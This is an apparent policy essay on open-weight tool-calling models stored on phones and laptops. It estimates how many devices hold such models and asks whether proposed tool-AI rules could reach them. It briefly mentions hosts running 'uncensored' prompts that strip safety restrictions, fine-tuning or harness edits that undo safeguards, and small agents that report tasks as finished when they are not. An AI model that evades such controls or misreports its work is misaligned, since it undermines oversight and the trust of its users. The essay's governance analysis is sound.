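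Later reports give both higher and lower numbers. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack found over 25,000 hosts in April 2026 using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The same kind of search found 1,139 in September 2025, but part of the increase came from Shodan getting better at finding Ollama. In May 2026, Cyera put the number of exposed servers at about 300,000.

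| Source | Date | Period covered | Ollama hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys, likely decoys removed | September 2025 | One day | 10,600 |
| SentinelOne and Censys | Published in 2026 | 293 days | 175,108 |
| Xu and colleagues | February 2026 | One year | 152,137 |
| Xu and colleagues | February 13, 2026 | One day | 16,059 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | One search | Over 25,000 |
| Cyera | May 2026 | – | About 300,000 |
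| Rapid7, reported by Cornelißen | November 10, 2026 | One day | 7,675 |

Cyera's figure is more than ten times any of the one-day counts, so it probably covers something broader, such as addresses collected over a longer period. The table is therefore not evidence that the number of hosts rose to 300,000 in May and then fell sharply.

Filtering alone can halve a count. Censys found 21,100 hosts in its 2025 scan, but many were probably *honeypots*, decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. Removing the suspicious ones left 10,600, of which only 1,500 responded to a simple question. Scanners also differ in where they look. Over a quarter of the hosts that Censys found weren't on Ollama's usual port, the only one that Xu and colleagues checked. Rapid7 found more hosts in Germany than in China, but the two long scans found far more hosts in China than in any other country.

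Censys also scanned for open control panels of the agent harness OpenClaw, which comes closer to counting agents. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the scan found two in January 2026, six days after the first version with a panel came out, and 85,478 by April 7. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) gives a figure of more than 54,000 from the same research, perhaps for a different date. Many people clearly set up agents on their own machines, but OpenClaw also works with hosted models such as Claude, and neither article reports how many of these agents used a local model.

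### What the scans miss

The scans miss nearly all the phones and laptops that hold such a model. They can't detect a laptop that runs Ollama with its normal settings. According to Xu and colleagues, the ordinary installation accepts only local requests, while the official Docker version can open the port to the network. SecurityWeek, citing Cyera, reported that Ollama accepts outside connections by default, but that is true only of some installations.

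Most home routers also block connections from outside, so a laptop with the riskier setting usually doesn't show up in the scans. Phones don't show up because the apps that run models on them don't need to accept requests from the internet. The scans cover only Ollama, so they miss LM Studio, llama.cpp and all other programs.

The scans also include many cloud servers, which aren't personal devices. So a scan can overcount the personal devices among the hosts it finds and still miss most of the personal devices that exist.

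The scans set a minimum for the number of home installations but give no useful maximum, because nobody has measured what proportion are open to the internet. Xu and colleagues found 16,059 hosts on their last day. If between 6% and 56% of those were in homes, that is roughly 1,000 to 9,000 home machines. If one home installation in 100 is open to the internet, the total is 100,000 to 900,000. If only one in 10,000 is open, it is 10 million to 90 million.

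### A worked range

A better approach is to start with the number of capable devices and estimate what share of them hold a model. The inputs below are round-number assumptions, not measurements, and cover only open-weight models that can call tools.

| Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphones sold in the past three years | 3.6 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Share with at least 8 GB of memory | 25% | 50% |
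| Laptops sold in the past four years | 800 million | 800 million |
| Share with at least 16 GB of memory | 30% | 60% |
| Share of capable phones that hold a model | 0.2% | 5% |
| Share of capable laptops that hold a model | 1% | 5% |
| Share of those devices with tools connected | 10% | 50% |
| Share of connected devices used as agents in a given month | 5% | 30% |

The sales figures are based on 1.2 billion smartphones and 200 million laptops sold each year, assuming all of them are still in use. The 8 GB threshold for phones is Palabrita's requirement for Gemma 4 E2B, and the 16 GB threshold for laptops is enough to run Gemma 4 12B. Lower thresholds would include many more devices, but the models that fit on those devices are rarely useful as agents.

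Google's managed service reaches far fewer phones. According to Muntenescu and Gaymond, its generative features need fairly recent flagships, while its older, simpler machine-learning tools work on more than a billion devices. Developers who bring their own model can support a wider range of phones but must test it on each kind themselves.

The low share for phones, 0.2%, is 1.8 million devices, about as many as a few specialist apps might account for. The high share would apply if several popular apps downloaded a model for ordinary users. The low share is higher for laptops than for phones because programmers have more reasons to run a local model, and programs such as Ollama make it easy.

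For the low estimate, the number of devices that hold a model is:

3.6 billion × 25% × 0.2% + 800 million × 30% × 1% = 1.8 million + 2.4 million = 4.2 million

The high estimate uses the other column:

3.6 billion × 50% × 5% + 800 million × 60% × 5% = 90 million + 24 million = 114 million

Multiplying by the last two shares gives the number of devices with tools connected and the number used as agents.

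| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Able to run a model | 1.1 billion | 2.3 billion |
| Hold the weights | 4.2 million | 114 million |
| Have tools connected | 420,000 | 57 million |
| Used as agents in a given month | 21,000 | 17 million |

If a single figure is needed, a reasonable guess is about 22 million devices, the geometric mean of the two estimates of how many hold the weights. There are probably more copies than devices, because people who run local models often keep several. Hosts in the SentinelOne scan had three or four models on average, though not all of those could call tools. If closed models were counted, Gemini Nano alone would raise the number of devices well above 100 million.

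The estimate for agents is the least certain, since the high figure is about 800 times the low one. Assumptions about memory account for a factor of 2 in that gap, the share of devices that hold a model for nearly 14, the share with tools connected for 5, and the share used as agents for 6.

The total depends most on the share of capable devices that hold a model, especially the share of phones. In the low estimate, raising only the laptop share from 1% to 5% brings the total to about 14 million, while raising only the phone share from 0.2% to 5% brings it to about 47 million.

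A single popular app could have that effect. If an app with 500 million users put a phone-class model on one in ten of their phones, it would add 50 million devices, without any of those users visiting Hugging Face or installing a program like PocketPal. Google made this easier for developers in July 2026, when it released a version of Gemma 4 E2B for the chip in its Pixel phones that apps can use offline (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone*). The developers of such apps can usually tell from their servers how many phones have downloaded the model, so their records would narrow the range far more than another internet scan.

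## Would rules that restrict AI to tools cover models on personal devices?

Most proposals for limiting AI would not cover open-weight, tool-calling models on personal devices, whether 4 million devices hold one or 110 million. The proposals set their limits by training compute or near-human ability, and a model that fits on a phone falls well short of both. Rules based on what a system could easily become are closer to covering such a model, but they are hard to apply to a file that becomes an agent only when someone runs it in a harness.

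### What the proposals would restrict

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has written one of the more detailed plans for restricting AI to tools. He is most worried about systems that can carry out tasks of many steps without much human oversight (autonomy), handle a wide range of tasks, including ones they weren't specifically trained for (generality), and match human experts at the tasks they do best (intelligence).

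The plan's requirements increase with the number of properties in which a system is strong. A system that is strong in two needs registration and an audited safety case, a documented argument that it won't do serious harm. A system that is strong in all three needs government approval before training starts. The plan also bans any model that takes more than 10²⁷ operations to train or runs at more than 10²⁰ operations a second.

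Aguirre puts small language models among the least troubling systems, because they are general but neither autonomous nor very capable. But he would not exempt open-weight models, and he wants regulators to assume that people will remove any safeguard they can.

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed *Scientist AI*, a technical alternative to agents that would explain and predict the world without having goals of its own. One part would form theories from data, and another would use them to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. The system could also check an agent's planned actions and block the ones likely to do harm. The proposal is a design for a safer system, so it doesn't by itself stop anyone from building an agent.

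*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of training and track AI chips to verify compliance. The treaty would also forbid research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. People would keep access to current, safe applications, which presumably include today's phone models. The researchers concede that the political will for this doesn't exist yet.

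US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban such systems. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and clear rules in place.

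The bill could affect small models through its ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of the six listed characteristics. These include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and a system's ability to modify its own functions.

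Cappelletti (2026) points out in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill has little chance in the current Congress. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would hardly affect phones, because it would restrict only AI that designs and builds better AI.

For comparison, two other instruments use thresholds based on training compute rather than agency. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model's developer must then test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's guidelines use a much lower figure, 10²³, as an indication that a language-generating model is general-purpose.

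China's draft export controls of October 2026 cover 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents, and apply to deploying restricted models overseas. They exempt technology already public through open-source releases, so a Qwen file on a laptop in Canada would be unaffected. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

### Training compute

Consider a phone-class model with 4 billion parameters, the size of Qwen3.5 4B. Suppose its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as Alibaba did with its older Qwen 3 models. The usual estimate of training compute is:

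operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to predict the next token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For this model, that gives:

6 × 4 billion × 36 trillion = 8.6 × 10²³ operations

The result is above the EU's indicative threshold of 10²³, so the developer has some duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. If the model has a free and open-source licence, the main duties are to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties don't limit what users do with their copies. The result is about one-twelfth of 10²⁵, the figure used in both the EU's systemic-risk rules and the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, and less than a thousandth of Aguirre's cap.

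The table applies the formula to other sizes of model, assuming 36 trillion tokens for each.

| Size of model | Weights at 4 bits | Training operations | Above 10²³? | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million (FunctionGemma's size) | 0.14 GB | 5.8 × 10²² | No | No |
| 4 billion | 2 GB | 8.6 × 10²³ | Yes | No |
| 9 billion | 4.5 GB | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| 27 billion | 14 GB | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
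| 35 billion, 3 billion active | 17.5 GB | 6.5 × 10²³ | Yes | No |
| 46 billion | 23 GB | 10²⁵ | Yes | At the limit |

A limit of 10²⁵ floating-point operations therefore misses almost every model that fits on an ordinary laptop. Compute is also a poor way to rank small models by risk. The mixture-of-experts model in the table uses less compute than the 4-billion-parameter model because the formula counts only active parameters, yet models of this kind are generally much more capable.

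A treaty could set a lower limit on training compute, but a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would still allow the 4-billion-parameter model, and a limit of 10²³ would block most new models for phones and laptops, along with much harmless research.

Any fixed limit also permits more capable models over time. Aguirre cites a study in which the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If language models improved at that rate, abilities that now require 10²⁵ operations would require only 8.6 × 10²³ in less than three years. Small models may reach other limits first, since they can store only so much knowledge.

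A phone running a small model falls even further below Aguirre's cap on running speed, which is 10²⁰ operations a second. A 4-billion-parameter model does about 8 billion operations per token, so a phone that generates 30 tokens a second does 2.4 × 10¹¹ operations a second. It would take about 400 million such phones, running at once as a single system, to reach the cap.

### Distillation from a larger model

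The 4-billion-parameter model may get much of its ability from a larger one. Suppose the larger model has 32 billion parameters and was also trained on 36 trillion tokens, which takes 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Suppose it then generates a trillion tokens of training data for the small model.

The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts the generation of synthetic data as part of a model's training compute. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating the data takes 6.4 × 10²² operations, which adds about 7% to the small model's total. The preamble doesn't mention the compute used to train the teacher model that generates the data, which is about eight times the compute used to train the small model.

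Aguirre would count both, for a total of 7.8 × 10²⁴, which is still within his limits. But he would also count all of a frontier model's training compute toward any small model it teaches. For example, Cactus trained its first Needle model on data from Gemini, so under Aguirre's definition this tiny tool caller has at least as much training compute as Gemini. This closes an obvious loophole, but it can also put a harmless specialized model in the same compute class as a frontier model.

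The precursor ban in the Sanders and Casar bill depends on what a system can do, so it would treat a model distilled from a larger teacher model like any other. The bill's 10²⁵ pause would need a rule on whether the teacher's training counts. The training cap in MIRI's treaty would stop developers from building stronger teachers but wouldn't by itself stop distillation from existing ones. The treaty's research ban might, because it forbids research that makes violations harder to detect, and a method for packing much more ability into a small training run would do that. Distillation doesn't affect China's exemption, which depends on whether the technology is already public.

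A model distilled from an agent's tool calls is likely to pick up the agent's behaviour along with its knowledge, so a requirement for non-agentic models such as Scientist AI would have to cover the training data too.

All these rules depend on honest record-keeping, because a model's weights show how many parameters it has, but not how many tokens it was trained on or which model generated those tokens.

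### Measured capability

A rule could instead apply to any model that exceeds a set score on a test. By this measure, phone-class models are far from superintelligence. Qwen3.5 4B scores 18 out of 100 on planning trips and purchases, and 26 on technical work in a terminal.

The score depends heavily on the set-up, however. In Wang and Huang's tests, the same 4-billion-parameter model scored from 0.15 to 0.97, depending on the harness. A regulator who tested it in a poor harness would underestimate it, and one who used the best current harness might have to repeat the test when someone writes a better one. Fine-tuning also changes the score. About 8,500 examples were enough to more than double FunctionGemma's accuracy on new phone functions, so a test of the original model is a poor guide to how modified versions will perform.

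The person who fine-tunes the model usually wouldn't come under the EU's rules either. The Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. For the 4-billion-parameter model, that threshold is 2.9 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning it with one pass over 8,500 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than a millionth of the threshold.

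The bill's precursor traits are much harder to measure than a benchmark score. It's unclear, for example, whether a phone-class model can "deceive humans". Wang and Huang found that small models often end a task as if they had finished it when they haven't. If deception means causing false beliefs, nearly every language model can do it. If it requires intent, a regulator would need a test for intent, and there is no accepted one.

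The phrase "modify its own functions" is just as open-ended. A laptop agent with shell access can edit the file that contains its instructions, and it could start a program that fine-tunes a copy of its weights. It would probably do this badly, but Reason's account of the bill mentions no minimum level of skill.

Reason argues that the bill would outlaw today's frontier models, since the bill's sponsors say current models can already hack into computers and automate research. That argument doesn't extend to phone-class models, which are far weaker at both. Casar also told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems. But if courts read "deceive" or "modify" broadly, the ban could apply to a 2 GB model, which its drafters didn't have in mind.

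### Agency

A trigger based on agency fits the purpose of a tool-AI regime best, but it is the hardest to apply to weights, because the same file can be a chatbot or, with a few lines of code around it, an agent. An inspector with only the file could test whether the model writes valid tool calls and how well it performs in a given harness, but could not find out how anyone uses it.

One solution is to judge the weights by what they could easily become. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plans, defines superintelligence to include a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the relevant capabilities. Aguirre's definition of autonomy similarly includes systems that someone can easily make autonomous. This wording prevents a developer from avoiding the rules by releasing only the weights and leaving users to supply the loop.

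Under Aguirre's plan, the classification of a phone-class model depends on whether its autonomy is "strong". Qwen3.5 4B completes 59% of a set of everyday tasks in Android apps. If that counts as strong autonomy, the model is both autonomous and general, so its developer must register it and get independent audits. If not, the model stays in a category with much lighter requirements. Aguirre describes small models as not autonomous, which suggests the lighter category, but today's small models can do much more in a harness than those of a few years ago.

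A non-agentic design has a similar problem. Even if a model only answers questions, a harness can prompt it for the action that would best achieve a goal, carry out that action and repeat the process. Aguirre admits it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests limiting its ability to plan or having it avoid questions about what to do. If the weights are open, users could probably undo either measure by fine-tuning the model.

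A rule could also apply to the harness, for example by limiting how many actions it may take without the user's approval. O'Reilly's bike-sharing agent stops after eight turns, while HONOR advertises more than 100 steps in one task. A limit of ten unapproved actions would allow O'Reilly's agent and restrict HONOR's, and an inspector could check both on phones bought from a shop. The rule would also have to deal with settings such as AI Edge Gallery's "Always allow". It would do little about people who write their own harnesses, since they could change the limit by editing one number.

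### Form of deployment

Governments can also regulate how a model reaches its users. China's internet regulator already keeps a register of generative AI services that run on phones, which includes HONOR's YOYO Claw. This works for models that are built into a device or come with an app, because a company chose the model and can be held responsible for it.

No single developer controls the whole system when a user runs a downloaded model, because different people trained the model, compressed it, wrote the runtime and connected the tools. The user may be the only person who deployed it. Under Aguirre's plan, everyone responsible for a highly autonomous, general and intelligent system would be jointly liable for the harm it does, except end users. Ordinary liability would apply to weaker systems, so an injured person would have to show who was at fault.

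The Sanders and Casar bill, by contrast, would ban possession. If a model on someone's laptop had a precursor trait, keeping the file would be illegal even if the laptop never ran it. The bill is the only one of these proposals that clearly applies to existing copies as well as new ones. Its criminal penalties cover reckless violations, according to Reason, and go up to 20 years in prison. A person who ignored a public warning about a specific model might be reckless, but someone whose word game had downloaded the file in the background, perhaps without their knowledge, probably wouldn't be.

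### Who could enforce the rules?

SentinelLABS, the research group behind the large scan of Ollama hosts, argues that open weights reverse the usual conditions for regulation, a change it calls a "governance inversion". With hosted AI, a few providers run the models, so they can monitor customers and cut them off. With open weights, responsibility is spread across operators in thousands of homes and server rooms, but those operators depend on a few laboratories for their models. In the scan, the same three model families were the most common whichever way the researchers counted, and one 4-bit format was on 48% of hosts.

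When someone misuses a model on a cloud server, the cloud company can switch the server off. Security teams can't do this to a computer in someone's home, and often can't find out whose it is. Researchers found at least 201 hosts with ready-made "uncensored" prompts that remove the model's safety restrictions. A provider of hosted models could have detected and blocked these prompts.

The argument applies better to laptops than to phones, because Apple, Google and phone makers such as HONOR still control the software on phones. The table lists the main places where someone could enforce a rule.

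| Point of enforcement | New copies | Copies already on devices | Cost to privacy and lawful use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release by the laboratory | Can prevent them | No effect on downloaded files | No monitoring, but lawful users lose the model too |
| Model repositories | Can make them harder to get | No effect | Records of who downloads what |
| App stores | Can keep them out of most phone apps | Can remove some through app updates | Stores decide which models people may run |
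| Operating-system permissions | Can limit their actions | Same limits after an update | Low on phones; high on laptops |
| Hardware | Can hinder training, but hardly affects use | Almost no effect | Very high if it includes personal devices |
| Online services | Can refuse their actions | Can refuse their actions | Identity checks, also for people without agents |

Governments could regulate the laboratories that develop these models because there are few of them, and stopping a release requires no information about users. But the laboratories are in several countries, so a US law alone wouldn't stop Alibaba from publishing the next Qwen. A law could also allow laboratories to release only models that haven't been trained to call tools, but other people can add that training, as the TinyAgent project did. Laboratories can do very little about copies that people already have, and Gemma 4's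 Apache licence lets people share theirs.

If a repository such as Hugging Face removed a model, many casual users would give up. But a 4-billion-parameter model is a 2 GB file, about the size of a film, and easy to share in other ways. Repositories could block known files by their digital fingerprints, but every new compression or fine-tuned version has a different fingerprint. They could also require identification for downloads. That would create a record of which models each researcher or hobbyist uses, but the record wouldn't include copies those people made for others.

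Apple and Google could reject app store submissions that connect local models to certain tools. They could also require developers to remove a model in the next update, which makes app stores one of the few ways to delete existing copies. Removal works best for models that came with an app, such as the one in Palabrita. It fails if the user turns off updates or has saved the file elsewhere. Android users can also install apps from outside Google Play, and laptop users mostly don't depend on a store. A broad ban could reduce privacy, because people who now process their messages on the phone might switch to hosted models.

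**Operating systems.** An operating system's permissions apply whichever model an app contains and whenever the user downloaded that model. If a phone requires the user to press "send", neither an old copy of Qwen nor a new one can text Ana by itself. Google could restrict which agents get permission to use other apps' functions, and regulators could require HONOR's agent to ask before certain actions. The phone can make all these checks itself, without reporting anything to the government.

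Strict permissions have drawbacks, though. On Android, the accessibility setting that lets an agent press other apps' buttons also lets disabled people use their phones, so removing it would harm them. Laptops are harder to restrict because an agent with a shell uses the same commands as any other program, and blocking those commands would break much of the software that programmers and office workers rely on. People can also avoid the restrictions by installing a different operating system, such as a version of Linux without them.

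An operating system could also search the device for forbidden weights. This would be far more intrusive because it requires scanning private files, and it would miss weights that the user had encrypted or converted to a new format.

Aguirre wants AI chips to report their location, connect only to approved chips, and stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing their licence. These controls are for large clusters in data centres, and they can prevent large training runs because training takes so much computation. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on one good consumer graphics card would take about 270 years, assuming the card does 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

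Running the finished model needs much less computation. Writing 5,000 tokens takes about 4 × 10¹³ operations, less than half a second of the same card's computing power, though fetching the weights adds to the time. To prevent people from running such models, regulators would have to extend the controls to personal devices, most of which are already in people's homes. Phones have secure hardware that checks whether the operating system is genuine, and a maker could perhaps use it to allow only approved models on the NPU. But a model can also run on the main processor, where its calculations look much like those of other programs. Aguirre himself expects compute limits to affect ever smaller clusters as chips improve, and eventually single graphics cards.

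Online services such as banks, airlines and email providers can demand confirmation, limit the number of requests or refuse automated access. They don't need to know whether an agent uses a hosted model or a local one, so these measures also work on copies already on people's devices. Rules could focus on actions with serious consequences, such as moving money or opening accounts, and leave harmless searches alone.

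Services would find it hard to distinguish an agent from a person, because an agent on a home laptop can use its owner's browser, passwords and internet connection. SentinelOne warns that websites tend to trust home connections, so attackers like to send their traffic through them. Stricter checks would probably require everyone to prove their identity, including people who have never used an agent, and would make it harder to use the internet anonymously. They would also block lawful assistants, such as one that fills in forms for a blind user, unless services gave approved agents a separate way in. Even then, a service can stop only the actions that reach it, so it can't prevent a laptop agent from deleting its owner's files.

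## Does the stock of models already on devices weaken such rules?

The models already on phones and laptops would leave a serious gap in a general ban on autonomous agents. They would be a nuisance for a licensing scheme, and they are irrelevant for now to a ban on superintelligence. How long this remains true depends mostly on how much the next small models improve.

The argument that the on-device stock weakens a tool-AI regime has four premises:

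1. Nobody can recall the copies.
2. The copies can act as agents.
3. There are many of them.
4. What they can do is what the rules aim to prevent.

### Nobody can recall the copies

It is mostly true that the models already on devices weaken such rules. Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a risk policy on December 3, 2026, acknowledging that it loses much of its control over a model once the weights are public and that the safeguards on its servers don't come with the download. The policy was gone from DeepSeek's website the next day, but Guancha quoted from copies that social media users had saved. Taking a model off its official page would likewise leave the copies people had already downloaded.

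Such rules can work without removing every model already on devices. Emission limits for new cars reduce pollution even though old cars stay on the road, because the old cars eventually wear out. Most copies of today's models will probably disappear too, as people replace their phones, delete apps or run out of storage.

The comparison doesn't hold for people who want to keep a model, because a file doesn't wear out and they can copy it to their next device. So the stock will shrink fastest among people who hardly knew they had a model and slowest among those who use one as an agent.

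### Can the copies act as agents?

The models already on devices can do short tasks. Qwen3.5 4B scores 80 out of 100 on customer service but 18 on planning trips and purchases, and a compressed copy on a phone probably does worse. This weakness at long tasks is the main objection to the premise. People who accept the premise can answer that the weights are only part of an agent and that anyone can put old weights in a better harness.

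Experiments in *WHALE* (2026) partly support that answer. They kept a model's weights fixed and let software search for a better harness, which can remove an obstacle but can't supply a skill the model lacks. On a document search task, accuracy rose from 26.88% to 60.61%, because the harness controls which documents the search returns and how many. On mathematics, the same method reached only 0.42%, while training the weights reached 15.42%.

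Other gains are smaller. *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports improvements from 53% to 62% on GAIA2, a test of general assistants, and from 40% to 50% on a set of terminal tasks. In *Pistis Technical Report* (2026), an optimized harness raised a 27-billion-parameter search agent's score from 26.8% to 28.6%. The same harness raised the score of GPT-5.5, a hosted model, by 4 points, so better harnesses don't necessarily narrow the gap between local and hosted agents.

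*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) compares harnesses when the agent gets many attempts at each problem. Optimized harnesses could raise the agent's first-attempt success rate while making it less able to solve the harder problems than it was in its original harness.

*CoTrace* (2026) cites work in which small models with fixed weights reached a large fraction of frontier performance through harness changes alone. That fits Wang and Huang's tests, in which changing the harness took one phone-class model from very poor to excellent. Such large gains are most likely when the original harness suited the model badly.

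*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) stresses the importance of a good frontier model for proposing changes that improve a harness. Rules that restricted frontier models would therefore slow such improvements, but people could still use the harnesses already published, which are as easy to copy as the weights.

Fine-tuning can further improve models already on devices. It raised FunctionGemma's score from 29% to 76% on a set of new phone functions, and *WHALE* found that a small change to the weights can make harness search effective where it had failed. So far, though, fine-tuning has mostly produced specialized models, and long tasks need general reliability.

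Another objection is that downloaded models fall behind because their weights don't change. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart. If that trend continued, a model downloaded today would be 28 points further from the frontier in two years. Gemma 4's general knowledge is already old, since most of its training data ends in January 2025.

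Old weights fall behind only if the most capable models keep improving. A ban on superintelligence that worked would slow or stop that improvement, so the copies on people's laptops would fall behind more slowly or not at all. Falling behind also matters less for some uses. An old model will lose to newer security software, but it can still rename files or fill in a form as well as it did on the day it was downloaded.

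### How much does the number of copies matter?

Between 4 million and 110 million devices may hold such a model, but only 21,000 to 17 million of them may run it as an agent in a given month. These totals matter less than they seem to for the danger any one person poses, because someone with one copy can make as many more as their hardware can run.

Osman (2026) writes in *The Desktop Frontier* that he once needed eight RTX 3090 graphics cards, released in 2020, just to load Llama 2 70B, and that the same cards can now run about 15 agents in parallel with Qwen3.5 27B. His company sells software for local AI, and he gives no speeds or context lengths, so the figure is only a rough guide. Still, one person who controls 15 agents can divide a job among them, which isn't possible with 15 phones that have different owners.

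Running many copies can also make up for some unreliability. If one attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the attempts are independent, and the user can recognize a good result, then:

chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has an 18% chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 86% of the time. Real agents would do worse, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Repeated attempts are also useless when a failure does damage, such as sending money to the wrong account.

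The number of copies matters mainly for enforcement. A government that doesn't want to search millions of phones has to ignore the copies on them or write an exception. A company barred from offering a hosted agent will then point out that anyone with a laptop can run one. The exception also needs a limit, and limits based on model size or test scores soon become outdated.

A rule can still work despite exceptions. Many countries let people brew beer at home without the licence a brewery needs. That works because home brewing stays small and its product, unlike AI models, doesn't improve much from year to year.

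### Do the copies do what the rules aim to prevent?

The answer depends on the rule. If the rule aims to prevent superintelligence, today's phone-class models are far from that. If it bans all autonomous agents, a Qwen model that sorts files on a laptop without asking already violates it, even if it does no harm.

A third aim of many rules is to prevent ordinary harm, and some harms require little capability. A laptop that generates 40 tokens a second could write about 35,000 scam messages of 100 tokens each in a day. Criminals have already used self-hosted models in their work. In the presentation *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Thompson, the director of the research group MIT FutureTech, expects that if small models gain advanced capabilities, both people in poorer countries and cybercriminals will get better tools.

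This is a good reason to worry about open weights, but a weaker reason to think they undermine a tool-AI regime. A chatbot without tools can write scam messages, and a tool-AI regime would still allow chatbots. The models already on devices weaken the regime only where the harm depends on autonomy, for example if an agent keeps up conversations with hundreds of victims by itself. Small models are less reliable at that, though it doesn't take much intelligence.

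### How capability at a fixed size has risen

How much today's weaknesses matter depends largely on how soon they will disappear. Google DeepMind reports scores for Gemma 3 27B, a laptop-class model from March 2025, alongside scores for its spring 2026 successors.

| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service with tools (τ²-bench) | 16.2 | 24.5 | 42.2 | 69.0 | 76.9 |
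| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench v6) | 29.1 | 44.0 | 52.0 | 72.0 | 80.0 |
| Finding details in a very long text (MRCR v2) | 13.5 | 19.1 | 25.4 | 43.4 | 66.4 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU Pro) | 67.6 | 60.0 | 69.4 | 77.2 | 85.2 |

The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 16.2 on τ²-bench, and 15 months later a model less than half its size scored 69.0. Even E2B, which fits on a phone, scores higher than the Gemma 3 model on that test. Part of the improvement comes from reasoning, which was off for Gemma 3 and which takes time and uses battery on a phone.

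The phone-class models improved less at two things that long tasks need. E4B still finds only about a quarter of what it should in a very long text, and it scores barely higher than Gemma 3 on MMLU Pro.

Independent tests show the same pattern in Alibaba's models. Artificial Analysis found that index scores rose between the previous generation and Qwen3.5 from 17 to 32 at 8 to 9 billion parameters, from 18 to 27 at 4 billion, and only from 13 to 16 at about 2 billion. The new models also wrote many more tokens to reach these scores. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on difficult factual questions rose only from 12.7% to 12.8%.

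Laptops have gained the most. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that runs on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory, the most that Apple offered throughout the period. On a single version of the Artificial Analysis index, the best score rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. Few people own a laptop with that much memory, but Qwen3.6 27B, which needs a fraction of it, scored 46. The article describes the rise as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months. That figure doesn't mean much, because a score of 20 on the index doesn't imply twice the intelligence of a score of 10. The scores also come from uncompressed models running on servers.

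### The densing law and its critics

The best-known attempt to turn this trend into a law comes from Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*. They define a model's *capability density* as:

density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score ÷ the model's actual parameters

A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. To estimate the reference curve, the researchers trained models with 5 million to 828 million parameters and measured how prediction error fell as the models got larger. They then used larger open models to convert prediction error into benchmark scores.

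Across 29 open base models, the logarithm of the highest density rose by about 0.007 a day, so the highest density doubled about every 99 days (ln 2 ÷ 0.007), or 3.3 months. A later version of the study, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, used 51 models and found a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to notes published with Osman's talk.

If density kept doubling every 3.5 months, it would rise 11-fold in a year, and a 4-billion-parameter model from December 2027 would match a 43-billion-parameter model from today. Phones would soon run models as capable as a good laptop model, so it matters whether the law is right.

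There are good reasons to doubt the rate. The reference models are much smaller than most of the models they help to measure. All five benchmarks are popular tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Developers can train for them, and none involves tools. Xiao and colleagues warn that the rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models. Several of the researchers work at ModelBest, which develops the MiniCPM models, and their main example of rapid progress is a MiniCPM model.

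In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) argues that the law can't apply to facts. A model can learn a general method for solving equations and use it on many problems, but it has to store the founding year of each university separately. Earlier research puts a model's capacity at about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Li tested open-weight models on 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Among 100 models with known release dates, newer models recalled no more than older ones of the same size.

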